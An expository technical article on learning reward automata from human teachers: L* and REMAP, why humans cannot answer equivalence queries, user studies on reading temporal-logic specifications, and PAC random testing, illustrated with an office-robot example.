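# Approximating equivalence queries when a human teaches a reward automaton

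## Reward automata and the question a human teacher cannot answer

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it a numerical reward, which it learns to increase by trial and error. Somebody has to decide what earns the reward, and for many tasks the agent's present situation does not contain enough information to decide it. For example, a robot that arrives at a desk should be rewarded only if it picked up a coffee on the way, but its position is the same whether it did or not. A reward automaton supplies the missing memory. It is a small finite state machine that reads the events of a run one by one, moves between states and outputs reward. Most of the literature calls it a "reward machine", a name from a 2018 proposal that *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) later developed in full.

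Writing a formal specification by hand often requires close knowledge of both the environment and formal logic (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023, *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*). People who know what they want from a robot rarely know formal logic, so researchers are interested in algorithms that learn the automaton by questioning a teacher. The classical algorithms need a teacher who can say whether a proposed automaton is exactly right and, if it is wrong, give a case where it fails. A computer that holds the correct automaton can do this easily, but a human generally cannot.

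### Label sequences and the machines that read them

The usual test bed is a gridworld office from Toro Icarte and colleagues. Its squares hold coffee, mail, an office, four marked locations, and decorations that break if the agent steps on them. A labelling function maps each step to a label, the set of high-level events that occur at that step. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) follow an agent that starts one square from the coffee machine, steps left onto it, steps back and walks two squares down to the office. The label sequence for this run is nothing, coffee, nothing, nothing, office. These labels omit the agent's coordinates but are enough to determine the reward, which is 1 for bringing coffee to the office.

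A reward automaton consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, a transition function that takes a state and a label to the next state, and an output function. The output depends only on the state in a Moore machine, and on the transition in a Mealy machine. In *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023) class reward machines as Mealy machines and note that each kind can be converted into the other. Toro Icarte and colleagues define a reward machine more generally, as one that outputs a whole reward function at each step. They also define a "simple" reward machine that outputs just a number, which is all we need here.

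Having a finite set of states limits what such a machine can express. For instance, it cannot make the reward depend on an unbounded count of the agent's visits to a place. The machine also depends entirely on its labels. Parac and colleagues point out that errors in detecting events lead to wrong machines, and that most learning methods assume a perfect detector. Their method instead uses the probability that an event occurred.

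### A small office task

In this example, an office robot has exactly one of five events happen at each step: c (it picks up coffee), m (it picks up mail), d (it reaches the desk), p (it tramples a plant) or n (nothing of note). Five events keep the example easy to follow. In the full gridworld, a label can be any subset of eight events, which makes 256 labels.

The person in charge wants the following. Reaching the desk with coffee is worth 1, and reaching it with coffee and mail is worth 2. Mail alone earns nothing. Trampling a plant before delivery ruins the run, whose value is then 0 whatever the robot does next. Delivery ends the task. The automaton that matches these wishes is the target, and with outputs on the states it has seven of them:

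| State | Value | c | m | d | p | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty (start) | 0 | Coffee | Mail | Empty | Ruined | Empty |
| Coffee | 0 | Coffee | Both | Done-1 | Ruined | Coffee |
| Mail | 0 | Both | Mail | Mail | Ruined | Mail |
| Both | 0 | Both | Both | Done-2 | Ruined | Both |
| Done-1 | 1 | Done-1 | Done-1 | Done-1 | Done-1 | Done-1 |
| Done-2 | 2 | Done-2 | Done-2 | Done-2 | Done-2 | Done-2 |
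| Ruined | 0 | Ruined | Ruined | Ruined | Ruined | Ruined |

The value of a sequence is the number on the state where it ends, so cmd (coffee, mail, desk) has value 2 and cpd has value 0. If the numbers were on the transitions instead, five states would be enough. The reward would come at the moment of delivery and nothing afterwards would earn more, so Done-1, Done-2 and Ruined would merge into a single final state.

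### The questions a learner can ask

In a membership query, the learner asks the teacher for the value of one sequence. The name comes from the original setting, where the teacher has a set of sequences in mind and says whether a given one belongs to it. For a reward automaton, the teacher answers with a number.

An equivalence query asks whether the learner's current guess, the hypothesis, agrees with the target on every sequence. If it does not, the teacher must also supply a counterexample, a sequence to which the hypothesis and the target assign different values. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) illustrates this with poker. The target is the set of all pairs of hands in which the first hand beats the second, and the learner proposes "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value". The teacher can reply with a pair of twos that loses to a pair of jacks, which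 the hypothesis wrongly includes, or with a queen-high hand that beats a jack-high one, which it wrongly excludes. Angluin lets the teacher choose any counterexample, and a successful learner must be able to use whichever one it receives.

In a preference query, the learner asks the teacher which of two sequences is better, or whether they are equally good. Hsiung and colleagues' algorithm REMAP uses preference queries instead of membership queries. Shah and colleagues combine the two, and also let the teacher answer a preference query with "incomparable". In support of preference queries, they cite earlier studies in which people answered membership queries relatively badly and made fewer mistakes with comparisons, but they add that a comparison is less informative.

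### One round of L*

Later algorithms build on L*, which Angluin (1987) published in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*. It uses membership and equivalence queries, and she called a teacher who can answer both "minimally adequate".

L* keeps the answers in a table. Each row stands for a sequence read so far, each column for a continuation, and each cell holds the value of the two joined together. L* treats rows with identical entries as the same state. Before L* can propose an automaton, the table must be closed and consistent. It is closed if extending any listed row's sequence by one event always gives entries that some listed row already has. It is consistent if any two listed rows with the same entries still match when the same event is added to both. L* adds a row if the table is not closed and a column if it is not consistent. *Coalgebraic learning* (Silva, 2016)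 sets out both checks with a worked run.

On the office task, the table starts with one row, the empty sequence, and one column, the empty continuation. The learner asks for the values of the empty sequence and of c, m, d, p and n. All six answers are 0, so the table passes both checks and the first hypothesis has a single state that gives every sequence 0. The learner then has no reason to make another membership query, so without an equivalence query, learning would stop with a useless hypothesis that fits every answer.

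The teacher answers no and gives the counterexample cd, worth 1. L* adds c and cd as rows and asks about each of their one-event extensions. Now the empty sequence and c both have the entry 0, yet a following d leads to 0 after one and 1 after the other. The table is inconsistent, so L* adds the continuation d as a column. That column shows in turn that cm differs from every listed row, because a visit to the desk after it is worth 2. L* adds cm, and then cmd for a similar reason, and the table closes:

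| Read so far | Value now | Value after a further d |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 |
| cd | 1 | 1 |
| cm | 0 | 2 |
| cmd | 2 | 2 |

The second hypothesis has these five rows as its states. It is much better than the first but still wrong in two places. The row for m matches the row for the empty sequence, so mail collected before the coffee has no effect, and mcd gets 1 where the target gives 2. The row for p also matches the row for the empty sequence, so trampling a plant returns the automaton to its initial state, and pcd gets 1 where the target gives 0. Suppose the teacher now returns pcd. L* adds its prefixes, finds that the rows for c and pc differ even though those for the empty sequence and p match, and adds the continuation cd as a column. This one column separates Ruined and Mail from Empty, and the third hypothesis is the target.

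The exercise takes three equivalence queries and 118 membership queries, for a task that can be described in one short paragraph of English. The general bounds are manageable for a computer. D'Souza (2020), in *Model Learning*, argues that L* proposes at most *n* hypotheses when the smallest correct automaton has *n* states, because every counterexample adds at least one new state to the table. *Learning automata and transducers* (2020) gives a running time polynomial in the size of the alphabet, the size of that smallest automaton and the length of the longest counterexample.

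That last quantity matters when a person answers the queries. L* adds every prefix of a counterexample as a row, so a run of forty steps can add forty rows to the table, each with its own extensions to ask about. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire showed that adding one well-chosen continuation as a column has the same effect, according to a survey by Frits Vaandrager that D'Souza's slides reproduce.

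### Two wrong hypotheses

Two further hypotheses are worth having at hand, because their errors are simple and point in opposite directions.

The plant-blind hypothesis treats p as n. It lacks the state Ruined, which leaves six states, and is otherwise the same as the target. Whenever it is wrong, it gives a sequence more reward than the target does, which is an overvaluing error. The mail-blind hypothesis treats m as n. It lacks Mail, Both and Done-2, which leaves four states. It gives some sequences less reward than the target does, which is an undervaluing error.

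| Sequence | Target | Plant-blind | Mail-blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| cd | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cmd | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| mcd | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| cpd | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| cmpd | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| cdp | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both hypotheses agree with the target on every sequence of up to two events. Of the 125 sequences of three events, the plant-blind hypothesis gets only cpd and pcd wrong, and the mail-blind hypothesis gets only cmd and mcd wrong.

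### Why a human cannot answer the equivalence query

In 1988, Angluin thought it reasonable to ask a domain expert to classify individual cases, but wrote that it "may be unreasonable to expect correct answers to equivalence queries" from such an expert. Shah and colleagues later called these queries "often impractical", and Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues called them "often not realizable" in *L\*LM* (2024).

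One obstacle is that the query covers all event sequences, and there are infinitely many. Even with five events and at most ten steps, there are about 12.2 million. Finding no fault in a large number of them does not prove that the automaton is correct because, as Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues recall, infinitely many automata fit any finite set of labelled examples. For example, one could extend the target with a chain of states that counts fifty idle steps and then gives an unearned reward of 2, and no test on shorter runs would reveal it. The solution in Vaandrager's survey is to assume a limit on the number of states in the target. A finite set of tests can then be conclusive, though somebody has to vouch for the limit.

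An equivalence query requires agreement on every sequence, which is more than anyone needs. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) note in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* that several reward machines can agree on every sequence the environment permits and differ on the rest. In an office without plants, p occurs in no attainable sequence, so the hypothesis that ignores plants is as good as the target until somebody brings one in. Considering only attainable sequences leaves fewer to check, but usually still far too many to go through by hand, and the human may not know which ones are attainable.

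A computer that has both automata in memory can check whether they are equivalent, even though there are infinitely many event sequences. It starts both machines together, feeds them the same events and keeps track of the pairs of states they reach. For the target and the plant-blind hypothesis there are at most 7 × 6 = 42 pairs. After c both machines are in Coffee. After p the target is in Ruined and the hypothesis is still in Coffee. After d the target outputs 0 and the hypothesis outputs 1, so cpd is a counterexample. If no reachable pair had different outputs, the search would prove the two equivalent. This method requires the teacher to have an automaton. A human teacher may have definite wishes about any run they are shown, but has no transition table to compare with the learner's. Hsiung and colleagues note more generally that exact equivalence queries may be infeasible when learner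 and teacher lack a common representation. The person could instead read the hypothesis and look for mistakes, and researchers have tested how well people do that with formal specifications.

Software engineers face a version of this problem when they use L* to learn models of programs whose code they cannot inspect, because such programs cannot answer equivalence queries either. *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (2019) cites Edward Moore's 1956 work for the result that equivalence with a black box is undecidable, and reports that practitioners approximate the query with many membership queries. Vaandrager describes a project that learned models of bank cards, each with four to eight states, using 855 to 1,696 queries per card. A machine can answer that many, but few people would answer a thousand questions to teach the office target, which is about the same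 size.

A human who feels that the hypothesis is wrong may simply say no, which is nearly useless to the learner. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof that no algorithm can learn automata with a polynomial number of queries if the teacher says no without giving a counterexample. The proof uses a target automaton that, like a combination lock, accepts only one secret sequence of *n* events. With an unhelpful teacher, each query rules out at most one candidate. If there are five possible events and the sequence has length ten, there are 9,765,625 candidates, though the automaton has only twelve states. If the teacher gives counterexamples, the learner can find the sequence with one query by proposing the automaton that accepts nothing, because the only possible counterexample is the secret sequence.

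Counterexamples are harder to get from preferences, because a preference gives only the order of two runs. If the human is shown only the run cpd, to which the plant-blind hypothesis gives 1, they have nothing to compare it with and cannot report what they think of the plant, so the hypothesis stands. Refuting a hypothesis requires a pair of runs that it and the target order differently. Comparing cpd with cd reveals the error, since the human prefers cd while the hypothesis assigns them equal value. Comparing cpd with cmd does not, because both the human and the hypothesis rank cmd higher. Similarly, cmd against cd is a counterexample to the mail-blind hypothesis, but cmd against an idle run is not.

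Comparing pairs of sequences cannot reveal every error. A hypothesis that assigns rewards of 0, 1 and 5 where the target assigns 0, 1 and 2 puts all sequences in the right order, so no preference query can distinguish the two. Hsiung and colleagues call this order-respecting equivalence. If the learner and the human have agreed beforehand that the only possible values are 0, 1 and 2, the ranks determine the values, but only once a run of each rank has appeared. For their theoretical analysis, Hsiung and colleagues therefore assume strong feedback, in which each counterexample comes with its correct value. This assumption is convenient, but it requires the numerical judgement that preference queries avoid. A milder remedy is to compare runs with a reference trajectory, whose value the learner already knows. If cd is known to be worth 1 and the human finds cpd worse, then cpd is worth less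 than 1, and the plant-blind hypothesis is wrong about it.

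## Experiments in which people judged formal specifications by reading them

The simplest substitute for an equivalence query is to show the person the hypothesis and ask whether it is right. A small automaton fits on a page, and supporters of automata often cite readability as an advantage. *RM-VLM* (2026) describes reward machines as "expressive, interpretable specifications". Such claims are common across formal specification, but researchers rarely test them. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret temporal logic specifications. In none of those papers had anyone other than the authors tried to interpret the specifications.

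Most of the evidence on how well people can check a specification by reading it comes from experiments with temporal logic formulas. These formulas use operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Each formula divides runs into those that satisfy it and those that do not, much as a reward automaton does if its only values are 0 and 1.

### Understanding a single formula

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested people on linear temporal logic (LTL), a standard temporal logic. After a preliminary round, they questioned 57 students in an applied logic course, 29 researchers who already knew LTL, and 11 students from a later year. Participants translated formulas into English, wrote formulas for English sentences, and said whether a run satisfied a formula.

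Reading formulas was easier than writing them. The two groups of students got 23% and 24% of the translations into English wrong, and the researchers got 15% wrong. When writing formulas, both groups of students got 47% wrong, and the researchers got 28% wrong. Judging single runs was easier still, with signs of a misconception in 82 of 728 answers.

Many mistakes came from the everyday meaning of words. "Red until Blue" requires the blue light to come on eventually, but half of the first group of students and 9 of the 11 in the second overlooked this. A mistake that was harder to notice occurred when participants were asked for a formula for "the red light is on in exactly one state". Some wrote that at some point the red light is on and then stays off forever, which also allows it to flash many times beforehand. Two formal-methods researchers and 15 students made this kind of mistake.

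These results are fairly encouraging for using reading as a substitute for equivalence queries, since most people can say what a short formula means. However, an equivalence query requires a person to judge every run, including runs they have not thought of.

### Judging all the runs that a specification allows

Siu and colleagues tested this harder skill on 62 adults, mostly volunteers from the general public, with some experts in formal methods. They used signal temporal logic (STL), which can put limits on measured quantities within time windows. For example, an STL specification can require a robot to reach a certain area within twenty steps. Participants considered a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team had to bring a flag home while avoiding stationary red robots. Each participant judged 30 combinations of a map and a specification, deciding whether every plan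 that satisfied the specification would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

Participants answered an average of 13.6 of the 30 correctly (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among three answers would give 33%. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, higher than the participants' average.

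The specifications came in three formats: the raw formula, an indented English translation and a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols cannot fully explain their mistakes. Longer and more deeply nested specifications were not significantly harder, though all of them were short compared with specifications for real robots. Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.28.

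Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. The 13 who knew formal methods well were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice. A learner therefore could not make the method reliable by accepting only the teacher's confident answers.

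Participants were also biased towards acceptance. They were usually right about valid specifications but wrong more often than right about those that allowed a loss, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. They also reanalysed the answers about single runs in Greenman and colleagues' study and found that people similarly had more trouble recognising a run that violated a formula than one that satisfied it.

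When a person teaches a reward automaton, accepting a wrong hypothesis is a worse error than rejecting a correct one, because learning ends and the agent trains on a faulty reward. A teacher who rejects a correct hypothesis is asked for a counterexample and may notice the mistake when they can't find one.

### Making people produce example runs

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve on these results by making people work through examples. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications for a similar game, this time choosing only between valid and invalid. A control group simply answered. Two other groups had to draw three winning runs that satisfied a specification to call it valid, or one losing run that satisfied it to call it invalid. In one of these groups, a program checked each run and rejected any that did not satisfy the specification.

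| Group | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62 ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Example runs, unchecked | 66 ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Example runs, checked | 67 ± 16% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% that guessing would give, but they did not differ significantly from one another. With 16 to 18 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The overall accuracy of 65% is not clearly an improvement on Siu and colleagues' 45%, because participants had one fewer answer to choose from.

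The bias towards acceptance did not clearly recur, as whether a specification was valid did not significantly predict whether people judged it correctly. But the unchecked runs suggest how a false acceptance can happen, because participants who wrongly accepted an invalid specification were more likely to have drawn runs that really did satisfy it. Three winning runs do not show that losing is impossible, and drawing them may have focused people on the cases that worked. Confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in any of the three groups.

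Drawing a losing run is much like supplying a counterexample, and people need help with it. Without a check, 34% of the runs participants drew did not satisfy the specification. A learner of reward automata can easily provide a similar check by running its hypothesis on the proposed sequence. If the hypothesis already gives the value the teacher wants, the sequence is not a counterexample. One participant had a good strategy for finding real counterexamples: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged."

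Even 65% would be too low for a procedure that repeats the question. On the office task, L* proposed two wrong hypotheses before the right one. If a teacher noticed each wrong hypothesis with a probability of 0.65, independently of the others, they would notice both only 42% of the time. L* can propose up to six wrong hypotheses for a target with seven states, and the teacher would notice all six about 8% of the time. The true figures could be higher, because nobody would miss a first hypothesis that gives every run 0, or lower, because later hypotheses tend to be wrong in fewer places.

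### Judging examples that a computer selects

People may judge specifications better if a computer chooses the examples they check. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad et al., 2026) introduces PICK, a tool for people who ask a language model to write a formal expression. PICK takes several candidate expressions and computes cases on which they differ. The person accepts or rejects each case, and PICK eliminates a candidate after two judgments against it.

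They tested PICK on crowdworkers with programming experience, using regular expressions and access-control policies. A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings, and in its basic form it can describe exactly the sets that finite automata recognise, which makes this experiment especially relevant here. The regular expressions and the policies each had a separate study, with different people in three groups of 50. One group read the candidates and chose one, or could say that none was correct. The other two groups judged PICK's cases, one with the candidates visible and one without. The percentages of correct outcomes were as follows:

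| Problem | Reading only | Cases, candidates visible | Cases, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings with b in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates (no candidate correct) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Access to accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Access to student grades | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Access to servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

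Judging cases gave a higher percentage on every problem, though the advantage was not statistically significant for variable names or for servers and firewalls. Also showing people the candidates made no significant difference.

The problem about dates is the closest to an equivalence query with a wrong hypothesis, because every candidate was wrong. Of the 50 readers, 32 chose one anyway, 13 correctly said that none was right and 5 were unsure. None of the 13 readers who regularly used regular expressions solved both this problem and the one about even positions. Siu and colleagues had suggested that people might avoid the bias towards acceptance if they chose among several specifications instead of judging one. Readers of the dates problem did choose among several, and most still accepted a wrong one.

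With the access-control policies, people who judged cases were two to four times as likely as readers to reject every candidate, even though one was always correct. Prasad and colleagues had not planned this comparison and did not test its significance. If the difference is real, judging cases replaces some false acceptances with false rejections, which harm a learner less.

In a further test on LTL, crowdworkers judged runs, which required no knowledge of the logic, and reached the right formula 56% of the time. Trained participants in two earlier studies, one by Greenman and colleagues, scored 43% and 44% on the same problems. But those participants had to write the formula themselves, so the comparison does not show that novices read LTL better than trained people do.

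PICK needs several candidates because it looks for cases on which they disagree. L* produces one hypothesis at a time, so a learner using the same technique would need to construct other automata that also fit the answers so far. Comparing the automata would not expose an error they all shared.

### How far the results apply to automata

The participants in these experiments read formulas, English text, decision trees, regular expressions and policies, but not automata. In related work on state machines, *Investigating the Readability of Formal Specification Languages* (Zimmerman, 2001) tested how six features of a language affect its readability, including how it represents state machines. *Automata Visualization for Validation and Verification* (2025) reports that some students cannot validate their own nondeterministic machines, in which one input can lead to several computations, and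 proposes a tool that traces every computation. A reward automaton is deterministic, so each sequence has only one path to trace.

Some of the difficulties with formulas should therefore matter less. A reader can follow a sequence through a transition table without knowing the exact meaning of "until", since each event requires looking up just one entry. The difficulty of considering every run probably remains. A person who traces a few successful deliveries through the plant-blind hypothesis will see the right value each time, and will find the error only if they think to try a run in which a plant is trampled.

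Learned automata can also be hard to read because L* does not name their states. The states in the office example have names such as Coffee and Ruined, but the reader of a learned automaton has to work out what each state represents. The automaton can also have too many transitions to read easily. Seven states and five events give 35 transitions, but with the 256 labels of the full gridworld there would be 1,792. Labeling the arrows with conditions such as "coffee and no plant" can make the diagram much shorter, but then the reader has to interpret logical formulas again.

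Still, a reader can establish that an automaton is correct on sequences of every length, which no finite set of test runs can do without an assumption about the target's size. Suppose each state has a description, such as "has coffee but no mail, and has trampled no plant". The automaton is correct if the starting state's description is true at the start, every transition leads to a state whose description is true after that event, and every state's output is the right value for any run that fits its description. For the office target, checking this means answering 35 small questions about transitions and seven about values. The experiments above did not test this way of reading, and people may well make fewer mistakes on such local questions than on a single question about all possible runs.

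Reading can also reveal that an event is missing. *ARM-FM* (2025) includes a checklist for critics of reward machines, which covers making sure that each state handles every relevant change and identifying missing conditions. Suppose the person in charge of the office also cares about spilled coffee, but the labelling function has no event for it. Every test sequence consists of existing labels, so none can contain a spill, and the automaton may pass them all. Someone who reads the list of events might notice the omission before a spill happens.

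## REMAP: testing the hypothesis on random sequences

A person who cannot verify a whole automaton can usually judge a single run, so the learner can draw sequences at random, ask the person for the value of each, and compare the answers with the values its hypothesis gives. Any disagreement is a counterexample. If the learner finds none, it accepts the hypothesis. It can still accept a wrong one, but the number of tests limits the hypothesis's likely error. Hsiung and colleagues use this procedure in REMAP, their algorithm for learning from preferences, and prove how many tests it needs.

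### From preferences to a hypothesis

REMAP keeps the same kind of table as L*, but it puts a variable in each cell because preference queries don't return numbers. It records every answer as a constraint, such as "cd is worth more than c". If the teacher finds two sequences equally good, REMAP merges their variables. Two rows then match if they contain the same variables, so REMAP can check whether the table is closed and consistent before any values are assigned. Once the table passes both checks, a constraint solver chooses a number for each variable from a list of possible values available to both the learner and the teacher.

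On the office task, the first table contains the empty sequence and the five single events, and the teacher finds them all equally good. That leaves one variable, which the solver may set to 0, 1 or 2. If it chooses 1, the hypothesis gives every run 1, and the teacher can return the sequence d (arriving at the desk with nothing) and its correct value, 0. REMAP adds the one-event extensions of d to the table, and the teacher finds them all equally good too. The new hypothesis therefore still has one state but gives every run 0. The next counterexample, perhaps cd with the value 1, forces REMAP to add states.

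Hsiung and colleagues prove that every counterexample settles the value of a variable, leads to a hypothesis with more states, or both. REMAP starts with one state and no known values, so for a target with *n* states it makes at most *n* + |outputs| − 1 equivalence queries, where |outputs| is the number of possible values. For the office target, this limit is 7 + 3 − 1 = 9. REMAP can finish sooner if the solver picks the right values. For the office target, the solver must pick them once the table contains a sequence of each rank.

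The proof assumes strong feedback, meaning that the teacher gives the correct value. A teacher who says only that the hypothesis has the wrong value rules out just one number.

Filling the table with preferences need not take many more queries than filling it with values, because REMAP sorts the sequences instead of comparing every pair. In the experiments with exact equivalence queries, the number of preference queries closely followed 0.21 × *N* ln *N*, where *N* is the number of different sequences in the table. L* would need *N* membership queries. For a table of 118 sequences, the number in the earlier run of L*, the trend gives about 119 comparisons, if it holds for a task this small. This count excludes the tests that replace the equivalence queries.

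### How many tests are enough

Random testing can give a guarantee called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Leslie Valiant introduced the idea in 1984, and Angluin's 1988 paper adapted it to learning with queries. The user chooses two small numbers, ε and δ, and a probability distribution over sequences. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's final hypothesis must give the wrong value to at most a fraction ε of sequences drawn from that distribution.

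If a hypothesis is wrong on more than a fraction ε of sequences, one random sequence misses the error with probability below 1 − ε. The probability that *m* independent sequences all miss it is at most (1 − ε)^*m*, so *m* can be chosen to make this probability small. With ε = 0.05, such a hypothesis passes 74 tests at most about 2.2% of the time.

But the learner may propose several bad hypotheses, each with its own chance of passing, and these chances can add up to more than δ unless the tests become stricter. The learner cannot divide δ equally among its equivalence queries, because it does not know the size of the target and so cannot predict how many queries it will make. Hsiung and colleagues assign δ/2 to the first query, δ/4 to the second and δ/2^*k* to the *k*-th. These shares never add up to more than δ, however many queries the learner makes.

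It remains to choose the number of tests at the *k*-th query, *m_k*, so that a bad hypothesis passes with a probability of at most δ/2^*k*. Since (1 − ε)^*m* is at most e^(−ε*m*), it is enough that e^(−ε*m_k*) ≤ δ/2^*k*. Taking logarithms and rounding up gives

*m_k* = ⌈(ln(1/δ) + *k* ln 2) / ε⌉.

Applied to the office task, with its limit of nine queries, the formula gives these numbers:

| ε | δ | Tests at first query | Tests at ninth query | All nine queries |
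|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 74 | 185 | 1,167 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 106 | 217 | 1,457 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 369 | 924 | 5,820 |

Greater confidence requires relatively few extra tests, because δ appears inside a logarithm. Reducing δ to a fifth adds about a quarter to the total, while reducing ε to a fifth multiplies it by five. The total also grows roughly with the square of the number of queries, because each query needs more tests than the last. With ε and δ both at 0.05, a target with 20 states and three values would need about 4,800 tests in the worst case.

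These totals assume the learner uses all the queries it might need and runs every test. In practice, testing stops at the first counterexample, so a wrong hypothesis usually takes only a few tests to refute. Only the hypothesis the learner accepts has to pass every test.

### Experiments with a simulated teacher

Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on 14 tasks, four in the gridworld office and ten in CraftWorld, a gridworld where an agent gathers materials and makes things from them. They took the correct reward machines from earlier work. Six of the CraftWorld machines were ambiguous because two different transitions applied if two events happened in the same step, so they had to add states to fix this.

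They ran REMAP 100 times on each task. For every test, the teacher drew a length from a geometric distribution, in which the sequence has the same probability *p* of ending after each label, and then drew each label uniformly from all possible labels. They generated the evaluation sequences the same way, with *p* = 0.2, which makes the average length five. The number of tests per equivalence query ranged from 25 to 500 and stayed the same throughout a run, whereas under the formula it grows. According to the formula with δ = 0.05, 25 tests at the first query would limit the error to about 15%, and 500 tests at a ninth query would limit it to about 1.8%.

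One measure of success was the share of runs that recovered the exact machine. The team counted a machine as recovered if it matched the correct one on every sequence in a large test set, which ranged from about 35,000 sequences for the smaller tasks to 24.6 million for the largest. Besides random sequences, the test set contained sequences that followed the correct machine's transitions, so it was much more likely than the teacher's tests to reach rare states.

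The other measure was policy regret, the reward an agent loses by training on a learned machine instead of the correct one. The team used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, to train agents on the correct machine and on the learned ones, then compared the agents' average reward per step.

As the number of tests per query increased, the probability of recovering the exact machine approached 1 and the regret approached 0 on all 14 tasks. With exact equivalence queries, REMAP recovered the machine every time and needed far fewer preference queries than with random tests. One likely reason is that random counterexamples are longer than necessary, and REMAP adds every prefix of a counterexample to the table. In the small office task, the shortest counterexample to a hypothesis that assigns 0 to every run is cd, but a randomly drawn one has about eight events on average.

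The teacher in REMAP's experiments was a program rather than a person. It had the correct automaton and ran each random sequence through both that automaton and the hypothesis, returning the first sequence on which they differed, along with its correct value. It answered preference queries by comparing correct values, so it never made a mistake or contradicted itself. It could also have answered the equivalence queries exactly. The experiments are therefore good evidence that sampling loses little compared with exact answers on these tasks, but they don't show how well sampling works with a human teacher.

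### Which errors random tests find

The small office task is simple enough that we can calculate how often a random test exposes a given error. The figures below are our calculations, not Hsiung and colleagues' results. They assume the same kind of sampling, with five equally likely events at each step and a probability of 0.2 that the sequence ends after each one.

Both the plant-blind and the mail-blind hypothesis go wrong only on runs that contain a c and, somewhere after it, a d. Let *w* be the number of events that may occur while the robot waits for the c and then for the d. A random sequence contains such a delivery with probability

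(1/0.8) × (0.16 / (1 − 0.16*w*))².

Here 0.16 is the probability that the sequence continues (0.8) multiplied by the probability that a particular event comes next (0.2). The factor 1/0.8 corrects for the first event, which always occurs.

If any event may occur while the robot waits, *w* is 4 and the result is 24.7%. Excluding trampled plants makes *w* 3 and the result 11.8%. Excluding mail as well gives 6.9%. The plant-blind hypothesis is wrong on deliveries that follow a trampled plant, which make up 24.7 − 11.8 = 12.9% of sequences. The mail-blind hypothesis is wrong on deliveries that include mail and no trampled plant, which make up 11.8 − 6.9 = 4.9%. The table adds the two wrong hypotheses from the earlier run of L*:

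| Hypothesis | Sequences with a wrong value | Average tests until a counterexample | Chance of passing 74 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| L*'s first: every run is worth 0 | 11.8% | 8 | 0.01% |
| L*'s second: mail before coffee has no effect, a plant resets the task | 10.1% | 10 | 0.04% |
| Plant-blind | 12.9% | 8 | 0.004% |
| Mail-blind | 4.9% | 20 | 2.4% |

Random testing would very probably reject all four hypotheses at the first equivalence query, even the mail-blind one, which is the hardest to catch. But the guarantee is weaker. With ε = 0.05, the mail-blind hypothesis counts as approximately correct, since it is wrong on only 4.9% of sequences. An agent trained on it has no reason to collect the mail, so it would deliver coffee for a value of 1 when it could have had 2.

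The percentage of wrong values is a poor measure of how much an error matters. By this measure, the plant-blind hypothesis is worse than the one that gives every run 0, even though the all-zero hypothesis would teach an agent nothing. The all-zero hypothesis scores well because a robot that picks its events at random seldom delivers anything, so 88% of random sequences are worth 0.

The percentage also depends on the probability that a sequence ends after each event, which has nothing to do with the task. If that probability were 0.1, sequences would average ten events, and the mail-blind hypothesis would be wrong on 8.2% of them and no longer satisfy ε = 0.05. The theorem holds for any distribution, but it guarantees a low error only on sequences drawn from the distribution used in the tests. A trained agent's runs don't come from that distribution, because the agent repeats whatever earns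 the most reward according to the hypothesis. If the shortest route to the desk crosses a plant, an agent trained on the plant-blind hypothesis may trample it on every delivery, and the hypothesis will then be wrong on every run.

Random sampling is very unlikely to find errors that appear only after a long and specific series of events. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 to any run that starts with a particular sequence of eight events, and 0 to every other run. A random sequence has at least eight events with probability 0.8⁷, and its first eight are the right ones with probability 0.2⁸, so about one sample in 1.9 million would earn the reward. The learner's first hypothesis would give every run 0, and 74 tests would refute it about once in 25,000 attempts. Otherwise the learner would accept it, and the agent would never receive a reward. The guarantee would still hold, because an error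 probability of one in 1.9 million is far below any practical ε.

The tasks in Hsiung and colleagues' experiments were easier to test with random sequences. Each label was a set of events, and a set drawn uniformly contains any given event half the time. About 4.9% of random sequences of such sets would complete a task with eight subgoals in a fixed order, where the agent may do other things in between and has nothing to avoid. If only one of five events could happen at each step, the figure would be 0.19%.

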